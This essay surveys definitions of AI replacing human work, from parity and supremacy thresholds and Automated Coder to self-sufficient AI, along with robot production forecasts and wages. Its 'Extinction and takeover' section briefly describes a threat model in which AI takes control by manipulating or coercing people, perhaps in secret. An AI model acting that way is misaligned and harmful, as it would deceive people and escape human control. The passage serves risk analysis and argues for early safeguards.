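| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 16 | 9 | 1 | 44% | 94% |
| 49 | 64 | 49 | 1 | 23% | 98% |

At A = 1, the sector is exactly at the boundary of parity, but firing everyone would cut its output by three quarters. It passes Cotra's 25% threshold at about A = 42 and Greenblatt's 5% threshold at about A = 1,480. If AI labor doubled every six months, the sector would take about 2.7 years to go from parity to the 25% threshold and another 2.6 years to reach the 5% threshold.

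Those intervals depend on the function and the doubling time, and real ones could be much shorter. In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028 and perhaps a 26% chance of full automation by then. If both forecasts are right, full automation also arrives by that date in 26 / 30 = 87% of the futures where parity does. The choice of threshold matters little to someone who expects such fast progress after parity. For people who expect slower progress, Cotra warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple a forecast of only a few years.

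Humans always add something in this function, so supremacy is impossible. But working with people also has costs, such as meetings, offices and the time that machines spend waiting for approval. If these costs total a fixed 20 units of output, then at A = 49 the sector produces 64 − 20 = 44 with its humans and 49 without them, so removing them raises output by 11%.

If the cost of involving humans is fixed, however, supremacy doesn't last. The humans add 1 + 2√A units, which is 15 at A = 49, less than their cost of 20, but 21 at A = 100, so they are worth involving again. For supremacy to last, the cost has to grow along with the AI. It plausibly would, since a manager who takes a night to approve a plan delays all the agents waiting for it, whether there are ten or a thousand. If working with humans reduced output by 30%, for example, the sector would reach supremacy at about A = 26 and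 stay there. This question doesn't arise in chess, because the human adds nothing.

### One task that AI cannot do

The square-root function assumes that AI can produce something alone. If the sector also has one essential task that only humans can do, its output is the function multiplied by a factor E, which is 1 if somebody does that task and 0 if nobody does. At A = 49 the sector still produces 64 with its humans, but without them it produces 0 × 49 = 0, and it would produce 0 with any amount of AI labor. The loss from removing the humans is 100%, so the sector has not reached adequacy, even if the task takes one person an hour a week.

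*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), which uses a model of economic growth, calls a task a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of an additional unit of it, also grows without limit. With unlimited computing power, human labor persists in the model if there is at least one essential physical task that machines cannot do at any price. With limited computing power, it can persist even if machines could do the task, because automating it costs too much.

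Some models make every input essential from the start. The square-root function belongs to a family in which a single number, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace another. Its elasticity is 2. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses the family's general form to describe how the tasks in a job combine. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) assumes an elasticity below 1 between people who check AI's output, people who do manual work, and capital. When the elasticity is below 1, output is zero whenever any input is zero. For example, Y = HA / (H + A) has an elasticity of 0.5. With H = 1 and A = 49, output is 0.98, and removing either the humans or the AI reduces it to zero.

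Both losses are then 100% however good the AI becomes, so anyone who applies the removal test to such a function is assuming that AI can never be adequate. *Chaining Tasks* instead uses its function to study how the economy responds as AI improves. An elasticity below 1 may describe very well how firms adjust to having slightly fewer people, but it is poor evidence about what would happen if they had none.

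The container terminals at Rotterdam show what can happen when people stop doing an essential task. Fortune (2015) described the terminal that APM had just opened there as "fully-automated". In October 2025 the port's lashers, who secure containers on ships and release them, went on strike. Their union said that no container ship could be loaded or unloaded without them, according to Maritime Professional's *Harbor Pilots Protest Pension Reforms, Rotterdam Port Container Traffic Disrupted* (2025). The union had an interest in saying so during a strike, and one of its officials told Bloomberg's *Strikes Worsen Shipping Congestion at Europe’s Two Biggest Ports* (2025) that the entire port was at a standstill, although the strike mainly affected the container terminals. But the union's claim about container ships was close to the truth. Two days into the strike, The Maritime Executive (2025)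 reported that container operations had mostly stopped and that the shipping company Maersk had warned customers of disruption at the main terminals, including APM's.

For the same reason, AI's share of the output is a poor guide to whether the humans could leave. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) in February that the tool had written 100% of his code for months. Cherny still checked the code and did not think people could be "totally hands-off" yet. If nobody checked it, the product might get slightly worse or stop working, and we can't tell which from the 100% figure.

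A test that removes everyone at once also doesn't distinguish a port that needs 500 lashers from one that needs five. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview about whether AI could survive without people, Cotra suggests a graded measure, the number of humans that a given population of AIs still needs. The same idea works for a sector. In the square-root example with A = 9, the sector could let 78% of its people go and keep 75% of its output, although it would lose 44% if it let everyone go. A sector with an essential task might be able to let go of everyone except the few who do that task, which is more useful to know than that it would lose 100% of its output without any people.

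### Automated Coder

The most widely discussed parity definition covers only coding. The AI Futures Project says that Automated Coder (AC) arrives when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) specifies in a footnote that an AC dropped into the company today, working alone and using at most 5% of the company's computing power, would be as productive as the human coders would be without AI.

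In the notation above, the footnote requires Y(0, A) = Y(H, 0), which is the boundary of parity. The two versions agree as long as the company cares only about how much coding gets done. If it also cares about money, it might prefer the layoffs a little earlier to save the engineers' salaries. The 5% limit matters because AI companies need most of their computers for other things, such as running experiments and serving customers.

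The AI Futures Project also describes AC as "full automation of coding", which suggests much more than parity. Suppose AI makes the company's engineers 20 times as productive. At parity, the AI alone produces as much as the humans alone would, which is a twentieth of what they produce together. Firing the engineers would therefore cut coding output by 95%. No sensible company would fire them, even though it would rather do that than give up AI. A company could therefore still employ every engineer it can find when AC arrives.

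One reader of the project's first update of 2026 objected that no company faces this choice. Either option would badly damage the company, and it would probably fall behind its rivals and go out of business. If two forecasters disagree about whether AC has arrived, they can't settle it by imagining what the company would do. The reader also thought "would rather lay off" could mean anything from a catastrophe, to a big but manageable setback, to the company having already fired its engineers because they weren't worth their pay. One of the forecasters acknowledged these weaknesses, asked for a better idea, and said the alternatives they had considered "all seemed worse".

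The objection is partly right. Parity picks out one point on the reader's spectrum, because it compares two losses and doesn't depend on how bad either one is. A company that would lose 95% of its output without its engineers and 96% without its AI has passed parity, though either loss would ruin it. But nobody could tell 95% from 96% by argument. The definition is therefore clear enough to use in forecasts, but whether a company has reached parity is far too hard to observe to settle a close bet.

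Another reader proposed watching for when a company's spending on AI reaches a certain fraction of its payroll. Accountants could measure that easily, but it wouldn't show how much the company's output depends on AI or on people. If competition had made AI cheap, a company might spend an amount equal to only 5% of its payroll on AI and still lose most of its output without it. A company might also spend more on AI than on people while the AI was still useless without them.

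Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, has a similar problem. It equals Y(H, A) / Y(H, 0), which does not include Y(0, A), the output of AI without humans. An uplift of 10 means only that removing the AI would reduce output by 90%. A reader of a later update by the AI Futures Project commented that any speedup multiplied by zero programmers is still zero. In the two functions above, at A = 49, AI makes the humans 64 times as productive whether or not the sector has an essential human task, but AI alone produces 49 if there is no such task and nothing if there is.

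The forecaster replied that AI is gradually taking over coding and will eventually do all of it alone, so uplift is a fair proxy for how close AI is to that point. This may well be true of coding, where AI has gone from completing single lines to building whole programs. But it is an empirical assumption, and it would be wrong if AI quickly took over most of the work and then stalled on the rest.

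### The first day and the first year

The result of a removal test also depends on how much time passes between removing the humans and measuring the output. At the internet provider's support desk, AI answers 9,500 of the 10,000 daily queries and about 48 agents answer the other 500. If the agents all left tonight, the desk would answer 5% fewer queries tomorrow, so it would easily pass a 25% threshold. After a month, 15,000 people would be waiting for an answer, and many of them would be calling again every day. But the provider might adapt, for instance by refunding every disputed charge under $50 without investigating, and bring its loss back below 5%.

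Taking away the AI instead would at first reduce output much more. The agents have about 333 working hours a day between them. If they ignored the hard cases and spent six minutes on each routine query, they could answer about 3,330, a loss of 67%, so the desk is well past parity on the first day. But if the provider had a year to hire, it could go back to 183 agents and answer every query, as it did before it had AI. It would then lose no output and the desk would no longer be at parity, although its wage bill would be almost four times as high. The formula gives a stable answer only if the number of people is fixed or output is measured net of what they cost.

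In AI research, the loss from removing humans might grow with time. Cotra wrote in early 2026 that if AI agents had to replace all the human researchers, they would probably get "catastrophically stuck" and progress would stop within weeks. At first, though, the agents would presumably continue the experiments they already had. For a milestone that includes manufacturing and war, Greenblatt explicitly allows the AIs a brief period to repurpose robots and factories, but the AI itself may not improve during that period. Without that second condition, AI that failed the test could pass it a year later because it had improved in the meantime.

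When Italy blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, researchers had an unusual chance to observe what happens when an AI tool is removed. They compared the activity of developers in Italy and elsewhere on GitHub, a code-sharing site. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that, among users affiliated with an organization, the likelihood of releasing software fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, while less experienced ones produced more and better work without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that the productivity of open-source developers fell by 6.4% during the ban.

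These studies of the same event reached conflicting results on whether output fell at all. They covered different developers and periods, and measured output differently. The ban was also only a partial removal, since it covered one product and people could get around it with a virtual private network. AI in 2023 was so much weaker than it is now that the percentages are almost no guide to how much output a ban would remove today. Still, if researchers can't agree on the effect of a removal that happened, estimates for hypothetical ones should have wide margins of error.

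People who lose a tool also change what they try to do. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, the contributors did work that would have taken the engineer more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently. Someone who writes three versions of a feature because AI makes them quick to write would have written one good version by hand, and lost much less than two thirds of the value.

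### Who counts as part of the sector

According to The Maritime Executive, Rotterdam's lashers worked for two outside companies, International Lashing Services and Matrans Marine Services, under contracts with the terminal operators. If APM had fired everyone on its own payroll, the lashers would have stayed. A removal test based on the payroll would have missed the workers whose absence stopped the ships.

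The same difficulty arises with AI companies. Cotra's 25% threshold involves firing the "members of technical staff", which leaves the executives, some of whom may be excellent programmers. The later definition of adequacy is stricter because it rules out all human AI research and engineering. Greenblatt removes everyone at the leading company who knows how to program or has done machine learning research, whatever their job title. This matters especially for AC. One reader of the AI Futures Project expected that managers who understand code would soon get working systems by telling an AI what they want, but wondered where a company without coders would find such managers. If the managers are former engineers who still catch the AI's mistakes, the company still relies on its engineers' labor under new job titles.

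Defining the removal by the work is therefore safer than defining it by the employer, so that nobody may do lashing, or nobody may do AI research, whoever pays them. The definition must also say where the work ends, because AI research needs chips and electricity, and people make both. Cotra treats AI research and AI production as separate domains, with chip factories, their equipment makers and power plants in the second. An AI company could then reach supremacy in research while depending on thousands of electricians. If the boundary expands to include everyone whose work the AI needs, the removal test becomes a test of whether AI could survive without people.

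### Why nobody would notice adequacy

Adequacy is the easiest threshold to define but probably the hardest to observe. If AI agents could do AI research alone at a thousandth of the usual pace, they would make as much progress in a year as an ordinary laboratory makes in about nine hours. Nobody could distinguish that from no progress, and no company would give up a year of research to test whether its agents had reached the threshold.

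Cotra makes this point about AI research, and would not have been "totally shocked" to learn that it had already reached adequacy by early 2026. Cotra thought the agents would more likely get stuck, but that tens of thousands of them, writing huge amounts of terrible code, might push the field forward a little over several years.

A company could reduce the uncertainty with a small experiment. It could give AI agents a copy of last year's code and a fixed amount of computing power, forbid humans to help, and see whether the models the agents trained got any better. Success would be good evidence of adequacy, but failure would be harder to interpret, because a hundred agents might fail within a month even if a hundred thousand would make slow progress over three years.

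Companies have more reason to discover the later thresholds. A company whose research would slow by only 5% without its staff might dismiss some of them to save money and then see how little its research slowed. After supremacy, a company that kept humans in the process would fall behind one that didn't, if the law let both choose. At parity, a company still wants both its people and its AI, so it has no reason to try working without either.

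## Definitions that require AI to survive without people

Some definitions apply the removal test to everyone at once, including the miners, electricians and chip makers who keep AI's computers running. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines the term as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could outlast humanity. If every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely", meaning until they hit physical limits.

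### Ability or deployment

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a similar test for AGI in a December 2024 post on X, quoted in ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*. An AI in a robot body is AGI if it could continue civilization independently after all humans disappeared. Buterin defines superintelligence separately, in terms close to Cotra's supremacy. It arrives when humans in the loop no longer add anything to productivity, as in board games.

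Buterin's test covers only the AI's abilities, because the test gives the AI a robot body. Cotra's also requires that the machines already be in place. Suppose an AI could run every mine and power plant, but people still run them and only a few hundred useful robots exist. The AI would pass Buterin's test but probably fail Cotra's, because the power would go out before it could build the robots to maintain the grid. Cotra allows that it might find a creative way around this.

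Self-sufficient AI should therefore arrive no earlier than Buterin's AGI if "civilization" means the industry that machines need. But if the word also covers courts, schools and music, an AI that only copies itself might pass Cotra's test and fail Buterin's.

Cotra calls the dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own production as soon as AI can handle it, because automation would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a thirty-year delay disagrees with her about the future, and that disagreement would not show up in a test of ability alone.

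The drawback is that one date now combines a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast of how quickly robots will spread. Suppose two people both expect AI to be capable of running its whole supply chain by 2035, but one expects robots to have spread through that chain by 2037 and the other by 2060. Their dates for self-sufficient AI are 23 years apart even though they agree about what AI will be able to do.

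It is also unclear how much deployment is enough. When the humans die, the AI needs enough robots to keep the power on while it builds the rest. A few thousand might be enough if its chips run on solar panels that last for years, but even a million might not be if the chips depend on a grid that fails within days and the robots are in the wrong places. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which machines do most of the work and nobody knows how replaceable the remaining humans are. Nobody can remove those humans to find out, and Buterin admits that his definition is very hard to measure.

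### What the machines would have to do

Without people, AI's most urgent task would be to keep itself running. Robots would have to maintain the power plants, the grid and the data centers, and replace whatever wore out.

The AIs could start making more copies of themselves through software, by compressing themselves into smaller models or making their code more efficient, so that more of them fit on the same hardware. Those savings would eventually run out, and further growth would need more hardware. In Cotra's example, robots would dig very pure quartz from specialized mines, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns with light. They would also have to build housing for the finished chips and new power stations to run them. The robots and lithography machines would wear out, so the AIs would have to be able to make those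 too.

To keep growing, the AIs would have to find new materials and sources of energy whenever the old ones ran short. They might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids. All this would take new science. Cotra thinks the hardware might become unrecognizable, perhaps microscopic machines that use common elements such as carbon and oxygen to copy themselves within hours.

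These demands go beyond adequacy in AI production, which only requires machines to produce something without people. Suppose 10% of the AIs' chips fail every year and the machines can replace only half of them. Production is adequate, but the stock of chips shrinks by 5% a year and halves in under 14 years. Self-sufficiency requires the machines to replace chips, robots, power plants and the factories that make them as fast as they wear out, all at the same time.

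In another respect, the definition is easier to meet than full automation of labor. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate what an economy would look like if it existed only to reproduce itself. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers would dominate, while consumer goods and most services would nearly vanish. Such an economy would not need waiters, doctors, teachers or lawyers, so AI could become self-sufficient while people were still better at many occupations.

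### Forty years between two forecasts

In her January 2026 post, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She defended the ten-year forecast in the Asterisk interview against Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%. His median was 50 years, or the mid-2070s, compared with the mid-2030s or earlier for Cotra.

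Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably outperform the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. She thinks such AI could direct human workers to build robots for it, and might need only a year or two to reach the point where machines do all the work of making more machines.

Lee starts with robots he has reported on. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where small Starship delivery robots carried lunches along the sidewalks. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had software that handled 99% of cases correctly a decade ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

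Human engineers built both of Lee's examples, so the examples are good evidence of how slowly robots spread under ordinary conditions, but weaker evidence of what would happen if AI better than any engineer designed the robots. Cotra's date depends on when that AI arrives. If it came in 2045, her argument would give a date in the late 2040s.

### Bad brains or bad bodies

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots were not very useful when they spoke. Cotra mainly blames the robots' bad brains, and thinks self-driving cars had the same problem. Lee puts more weight on their bodies, especially their hands. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose argument came up in the debate, counts about 17,000 touch receptors in the hand and says current approaches to training robots don't try to reproduce them.

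Having a person control the robot remotely can separate the two explanations, because if the robot then succeeds, its body was good enough. Understanding AI, Lee's own newsletter, reports that Tesla apparently had people steer its Optimus robots at a 2024 event because the hardware could tend bar but the software could not. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a similar demonstration, in which an operator wearing a headset had the humanoid robot NEO load a dishwasher and fold laundry. It also notes that people who have lost their arms can farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch.

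Better AI models have since improved robot control considerably. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that could control robot arms directly. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that it briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built for the purpose. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, 30 times each. According to ifeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts. Changing the model more than doubled the score, which strongly supports Cotra's view of where the bottleneck was.

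The same models are still far from doing a day's work. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but completed a round puzzle in only two of 20. It took 18.56 seconds to select each action, and putting a pen in a pen holder took four hours and cost $55. Huxiu compares this with a BMW production line that allows 37 seconds for each part, about as long as Astra takes to select two actions.

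Tests of a whole humanoid body gave similarly uneven results. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with three-fingered hands. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a toy piano and at fitting parts onto a moving cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Since NEO could load a dishwasher with a person in control, the AI controlling the robot is probably still much of the problem.

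Today's robot bodies may be unable to do some work, however capable the AI controlling them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that only 33% of the work in its self-reproducing economy requires movement and manual dexterity, and that existing kinds of machine could do most of that. The hardest tasks are threading floppy cables and working by touch on parts that are out of sight, such as a connector behind a panel. The paper's guess is that if everything had to be automated now, "a few percent would defeat us".

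The few percent of tasks that robots couldn't do hardly matter for economic growth, the subject of the series, because people would still be around to do jobs such as plugging in cables in the dark. Without people, the machines would eventually stop if one of those tasks were essential and the equipment couldn't be redesigned to avoid it. The series is therefore good evidence that robots could do nearly all the work, but much weaker evidence that AI could survive without people.

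### Robots that wear out

Lee also complains that robot bodies break. A human body can work for decades, he says, while a million-dollar prototype runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. He argues that a robot is not worth buying if it has to return to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

Without people, the robots' survival would depend on how long each one lasts. Suppose it takes 20 weeks of robot labor to replace one robot, including mining the materials and making the parts. If robots last 40 weeks, half of their labor goes into replacing robots. If they last five years, the share is about 8%. If they last less than 20 weeks, they wear out faster than they can replace themselves, however skilled they are. Repairs change these figures, since replacing an elbow motor takes far less labor than replacing a whole robot, but the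 same robots have to do the repairs.

Robot hands are especially hard to make durable. In *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2026) quotes Alberto Rodriguez of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, who says that many current hands sacrifice reliability and ease of manufacture. The article adds that hands the shape and size of a human's are, for now, good only for research and demos. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats toughness as an ordinary engineering problem, because industrial arms already lift up to 2,300 kg and come in sealed versions for foundries. That is a fair reply about arms, but it is less convincing about hands, where strength, fine control and durability compete for the same small space.

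### How fast robots could multiply

Lee expects that even with a perfect prototype, building 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Cotra asked him whether a clear trend of production doubling every year would justify extrapolating to the number that self-sufficient AI needs. Lee agreed that manufacturing is quite predictable once it has started, but said repairability is not.

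*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the world made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research and marketing, and that output had been doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots have become useful enough. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts would be high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, because current supply is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They conclude that production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

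If output reached 5 million a year at that point and then doubled annually, the world would have built 10 million humanoids about four years after the surge began, 100 million after seven, and a billion after ten, including any that had since broken. A tenfold difference in how many robots AI needs therefore moves the date by only about three years. Lee's 10 to 20 years looks somewhat slow on these assumptions, but the surge depends on robots that can do most manual work. For 100 million robots to exist by early 2036, robots would have to reach that level of ability by about the start of 2029. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion, so AI managers and robots that build robots could speed it up.

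Some market forecasts don't assume such a surge and are closer to Lee's pace. AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Berg Insight that annual shipments will reach 26 million in 2040. If shipments grew to that level at a steady rate from about 50,000 in 2026, manufacturers would have shipped roughly 70 million robots in total by then.

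Humanoid shipments are growing fast. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The nine-month total is more than twice Denain and Rivière's figure for all of 2025.

Most of these robots do little that would help AI survive. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*, entertainment, research and collecting training data together accounted for over 60% of shipments in the first half of the year. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%, together about 4,000 machines. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops.

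A few humanoid robots do real production work. Robots from the Chinese company Agibot sort good products from faulty ones in a factory. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), the first workstation took about four months to set up and later ones took one to two weeks. If that holds for harder jobs, deployment could speed up greatly once robots can do each job at one site.

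Lee said in the debate that a rapid increase in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The 2026 shipments are some evidence that he was. But he had in mind cheap, reliable robots that can do most tasks despite poor hands, and a robot that greets shoppers isn't evidence that anyone can build those.

### Chip plants without their engineers

Lee doubts that AI would know enough to keep the chip industry going. He imagines everyone who works in it disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that no manual contains, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

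Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this tacit knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese workers' jobs is profitable. Cotra also argues that AI may become a good enough learner to fill in what is missing by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds that once one AI has learned a skill, it can be copied any number of times.

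In Lee's scenario, the newcomers have never worked in a chip plant. Because Cotra's definition requires deployment, AI would normally have been running the plants before the humans died and would already have dealt with most of the plants' faults. Lee's scenario is therefore a stronger objection to Buterin's test, which an AI could face without any such experience. It works against Cotra's definition only if companies would leave the difficult faults to people until the end.

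They then disagreed about whether companies would automate the plants at all. Lee asked whether people limit a plant's output. If they don't, automation saves only their salaries, and the most routine tasks are probably automated already. Clara Collier, the moderator, pointed out that efforts to build chip plants in the United States keep running into a shortage of trained staff. Cotra argued that the profit would come from building more plants, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the leading chip maker, can produce. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but suspected that the shortage is of expertise that is hard to write down.

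Cotra has the stronger argument for most of the workforce, since demand for chips gives companies good reason to automate scarce labor. The incentive is much weaker for the last few workers. Suppose a plant employs 2,000 people at $100,000 a year each, or $200 million in total. After it automates 99% of the jobs, the remaining 20 people cost $2 million a year. Developing robots for their assorted tasks could easily cost more than it saves. The plant would have a reason to replace them only if they slowed down everything else, or if general-purpose robots had become cheap and capable enough to do their work without special development.

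### Mines in Chile

Lee expects companies throughout the economy to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialized machines, hire a person for the rest, and expand the combined system. For example, a robot bolted to the factory floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid if someone puts the box of parts next to it.

The remaining work would also be scattered across many places. People climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Collier raised the related problem that chip production depends on thousands of upstream products, and training AI on each one may not be very profitable.

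Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training. She expects physical work to follow the same path, without anyone having to automate each mine individually. If she is right, the obscure tasks will be automated soon after the common ones. But if robots remain specialized, the many small jobs could delay self-sufficiency for decades after the big ones are automated, which would make Lee's median much more reasonable.

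### Routes around robots

Machines made of steel and plastic may never match the human body, which can heal its own cuts. Lee compares the problem to building a mechanical bird. Airplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Machines that equal human workers might similarly require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

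Cotra draws the opposite conclusion from the same possibility. Superintelligent AI in a data center might direct people and robots in laboratory biology to produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. It could then skip the humanoids, the mines and the lithography machines. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar (2025), puts such technology last of three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robot factories copy themselves about once a year, and in the third, nanotechnology copies itself in days or weeks.

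Lee accepts that sufficiently smart AI would probably invent radically new technology, but he and Cotra disagree about how quickly an intelligence far above ours could do so. Shipments of humanoid robots are not evidence about that speed. Having two routes makes Cotra's forecast harder to refute, because slow progress in robotics would count against only one of them.

### AI that still needs some people

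Cotra regards full self-sufficiency as a late milestone and expects weaker versions to matter more for policy. In one of them, about a thousand unskilled people work alongside millions of robots. The people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical tasks the AI tells them to do, relying on it for all the knowledge the work requires.

Lee thinks such a society could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything cost-effectively, which would put his median at about 40 years or less. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because of all the mines and telephone poles. He also argues that if a thousand bodies were enough, AI could manage with humanoids that broke down every week, since it could keep repairing or replacing them. By that reasoning, the version with a thousand people would bring the date forward much less than the version with tens of millions.

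Cotra gave no dates for the weaker versions, but they cannot come later than the full one. AI-directed labor also needs little new hardware. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a scenario in which workers carry phones whose cameras and microphones let AI advise them in real time. If expert-level AI arrives in the early 2030s, as Cotra expects, a version with millions of directed workers could arrive at the same time or soon after, a year or two before the robots are ready.

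The number of people AI needs doesn't fully measure its dependence on them. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of humans, and Lee gives the same figure for a society that AI runs completely. But today's workers include engineers whose jobs other people couldn't do by following instructions through an earpiece.

Going from 10 million people to 1,000 means halving the number about 13 times. That takes about 13 years if the number halves every year, and less than seven if it halves every six months. Getting from 1,000 to one takes another ten halvings. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time, because they could then tell whether her forecast was on course long before the number reached zero.

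### Extinction and takeover

Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world, and she chose this milestone partly for its connection to human extinction. AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would soon stop working. The probability that AI has wiped out humanity and survived by a given date therefore cannot be higher than the probability that AI is self-sufficient by then. This limit doesn't apply to extinction caused by AI that is indifferent to its own survival or misjudges what it needs, or by people who use AI to make a weapon.

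Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take control of the world without killing everyone, while people still did essential physical work for it, as in the society with earpieces. It could also manipulate or coerce people into building what it lacked, perhaps in secret. This would be easier the fewer people it needed, and if it needed only thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing helpers might be enough. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place, and suggests watching for AI systems that take steps toward supporting themselves.

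## Work kept for humans, and what happens to wages

People might keep some jobs even if machines could work without any human help. A jury has to consist of people, so a machine that weighed evidence better than any juror still couldn't serve on one. Many voters would want a human president, many churchgoers a human priest, and a few diners a human waiter. If machines did everything else, some definitions would count humans as fully replaced and others would not.

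### Jobs that only a person can hold

Surveys usually exclude work kept for humans, as AI Impacts did for HLMI and FAOL. Otherwise a law requiring human jurors could prevent HLMI from ever counting as achieved, and respondents would partly be forecasting law and custom.

The line is hard to draw, because a law can reserve a position for a person without reserving the work. Suppose the law requires a human judge for every case. The judge used to spend ten hours on a ruling and now spends two minutes reading and signing one that AI wrote. AI has cut the judge's time per ruling by 99.7%, but each ruling still requires a judge. Whether the judge still does anything important depends on how often he refuses to sign.

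The exclusion also doesn't account for how much people spend on human work. This hardly matters if the only jobs left are those of jurors and priests. But if people spend a growing share of their money on services they want from a human, HLMI could arrive while most adults still have jobs.

### Paying for the human

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects spending to shift toward the "relational sector", his term for goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, he argues, people will become richer in real terms and buy more of what rich people like. Something similar happened to farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, although Americans eat more. Imas cites research that attributes over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter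 to changes in prices.

He also has experimental evidence that exclusivity adds more value to human-made art than to AI-generated art. When people bid for prints, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and of an AI-generated print by 21%.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell shows how even a mild preference for humans could come to dominate spending. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods a person consumes, L the quantity of human services, and u the person's satisfaction:

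u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, while human services can provide only one. But the number of humans is limited, whereas machines can keep making more goods, and each extra good adds less satisfaction than the one before. If L stays at 1, people spend 9% of their money on human services when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10.

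Trammell nevertheless thinks this probably won't happen, because machines will also invent new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend all their extra money on singers, but people invented cars and smartphones. Watching human performances also takes time that people could spend on machine-made entertainment, which is a serious drawback if the machine-made entertainment is much better. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers.

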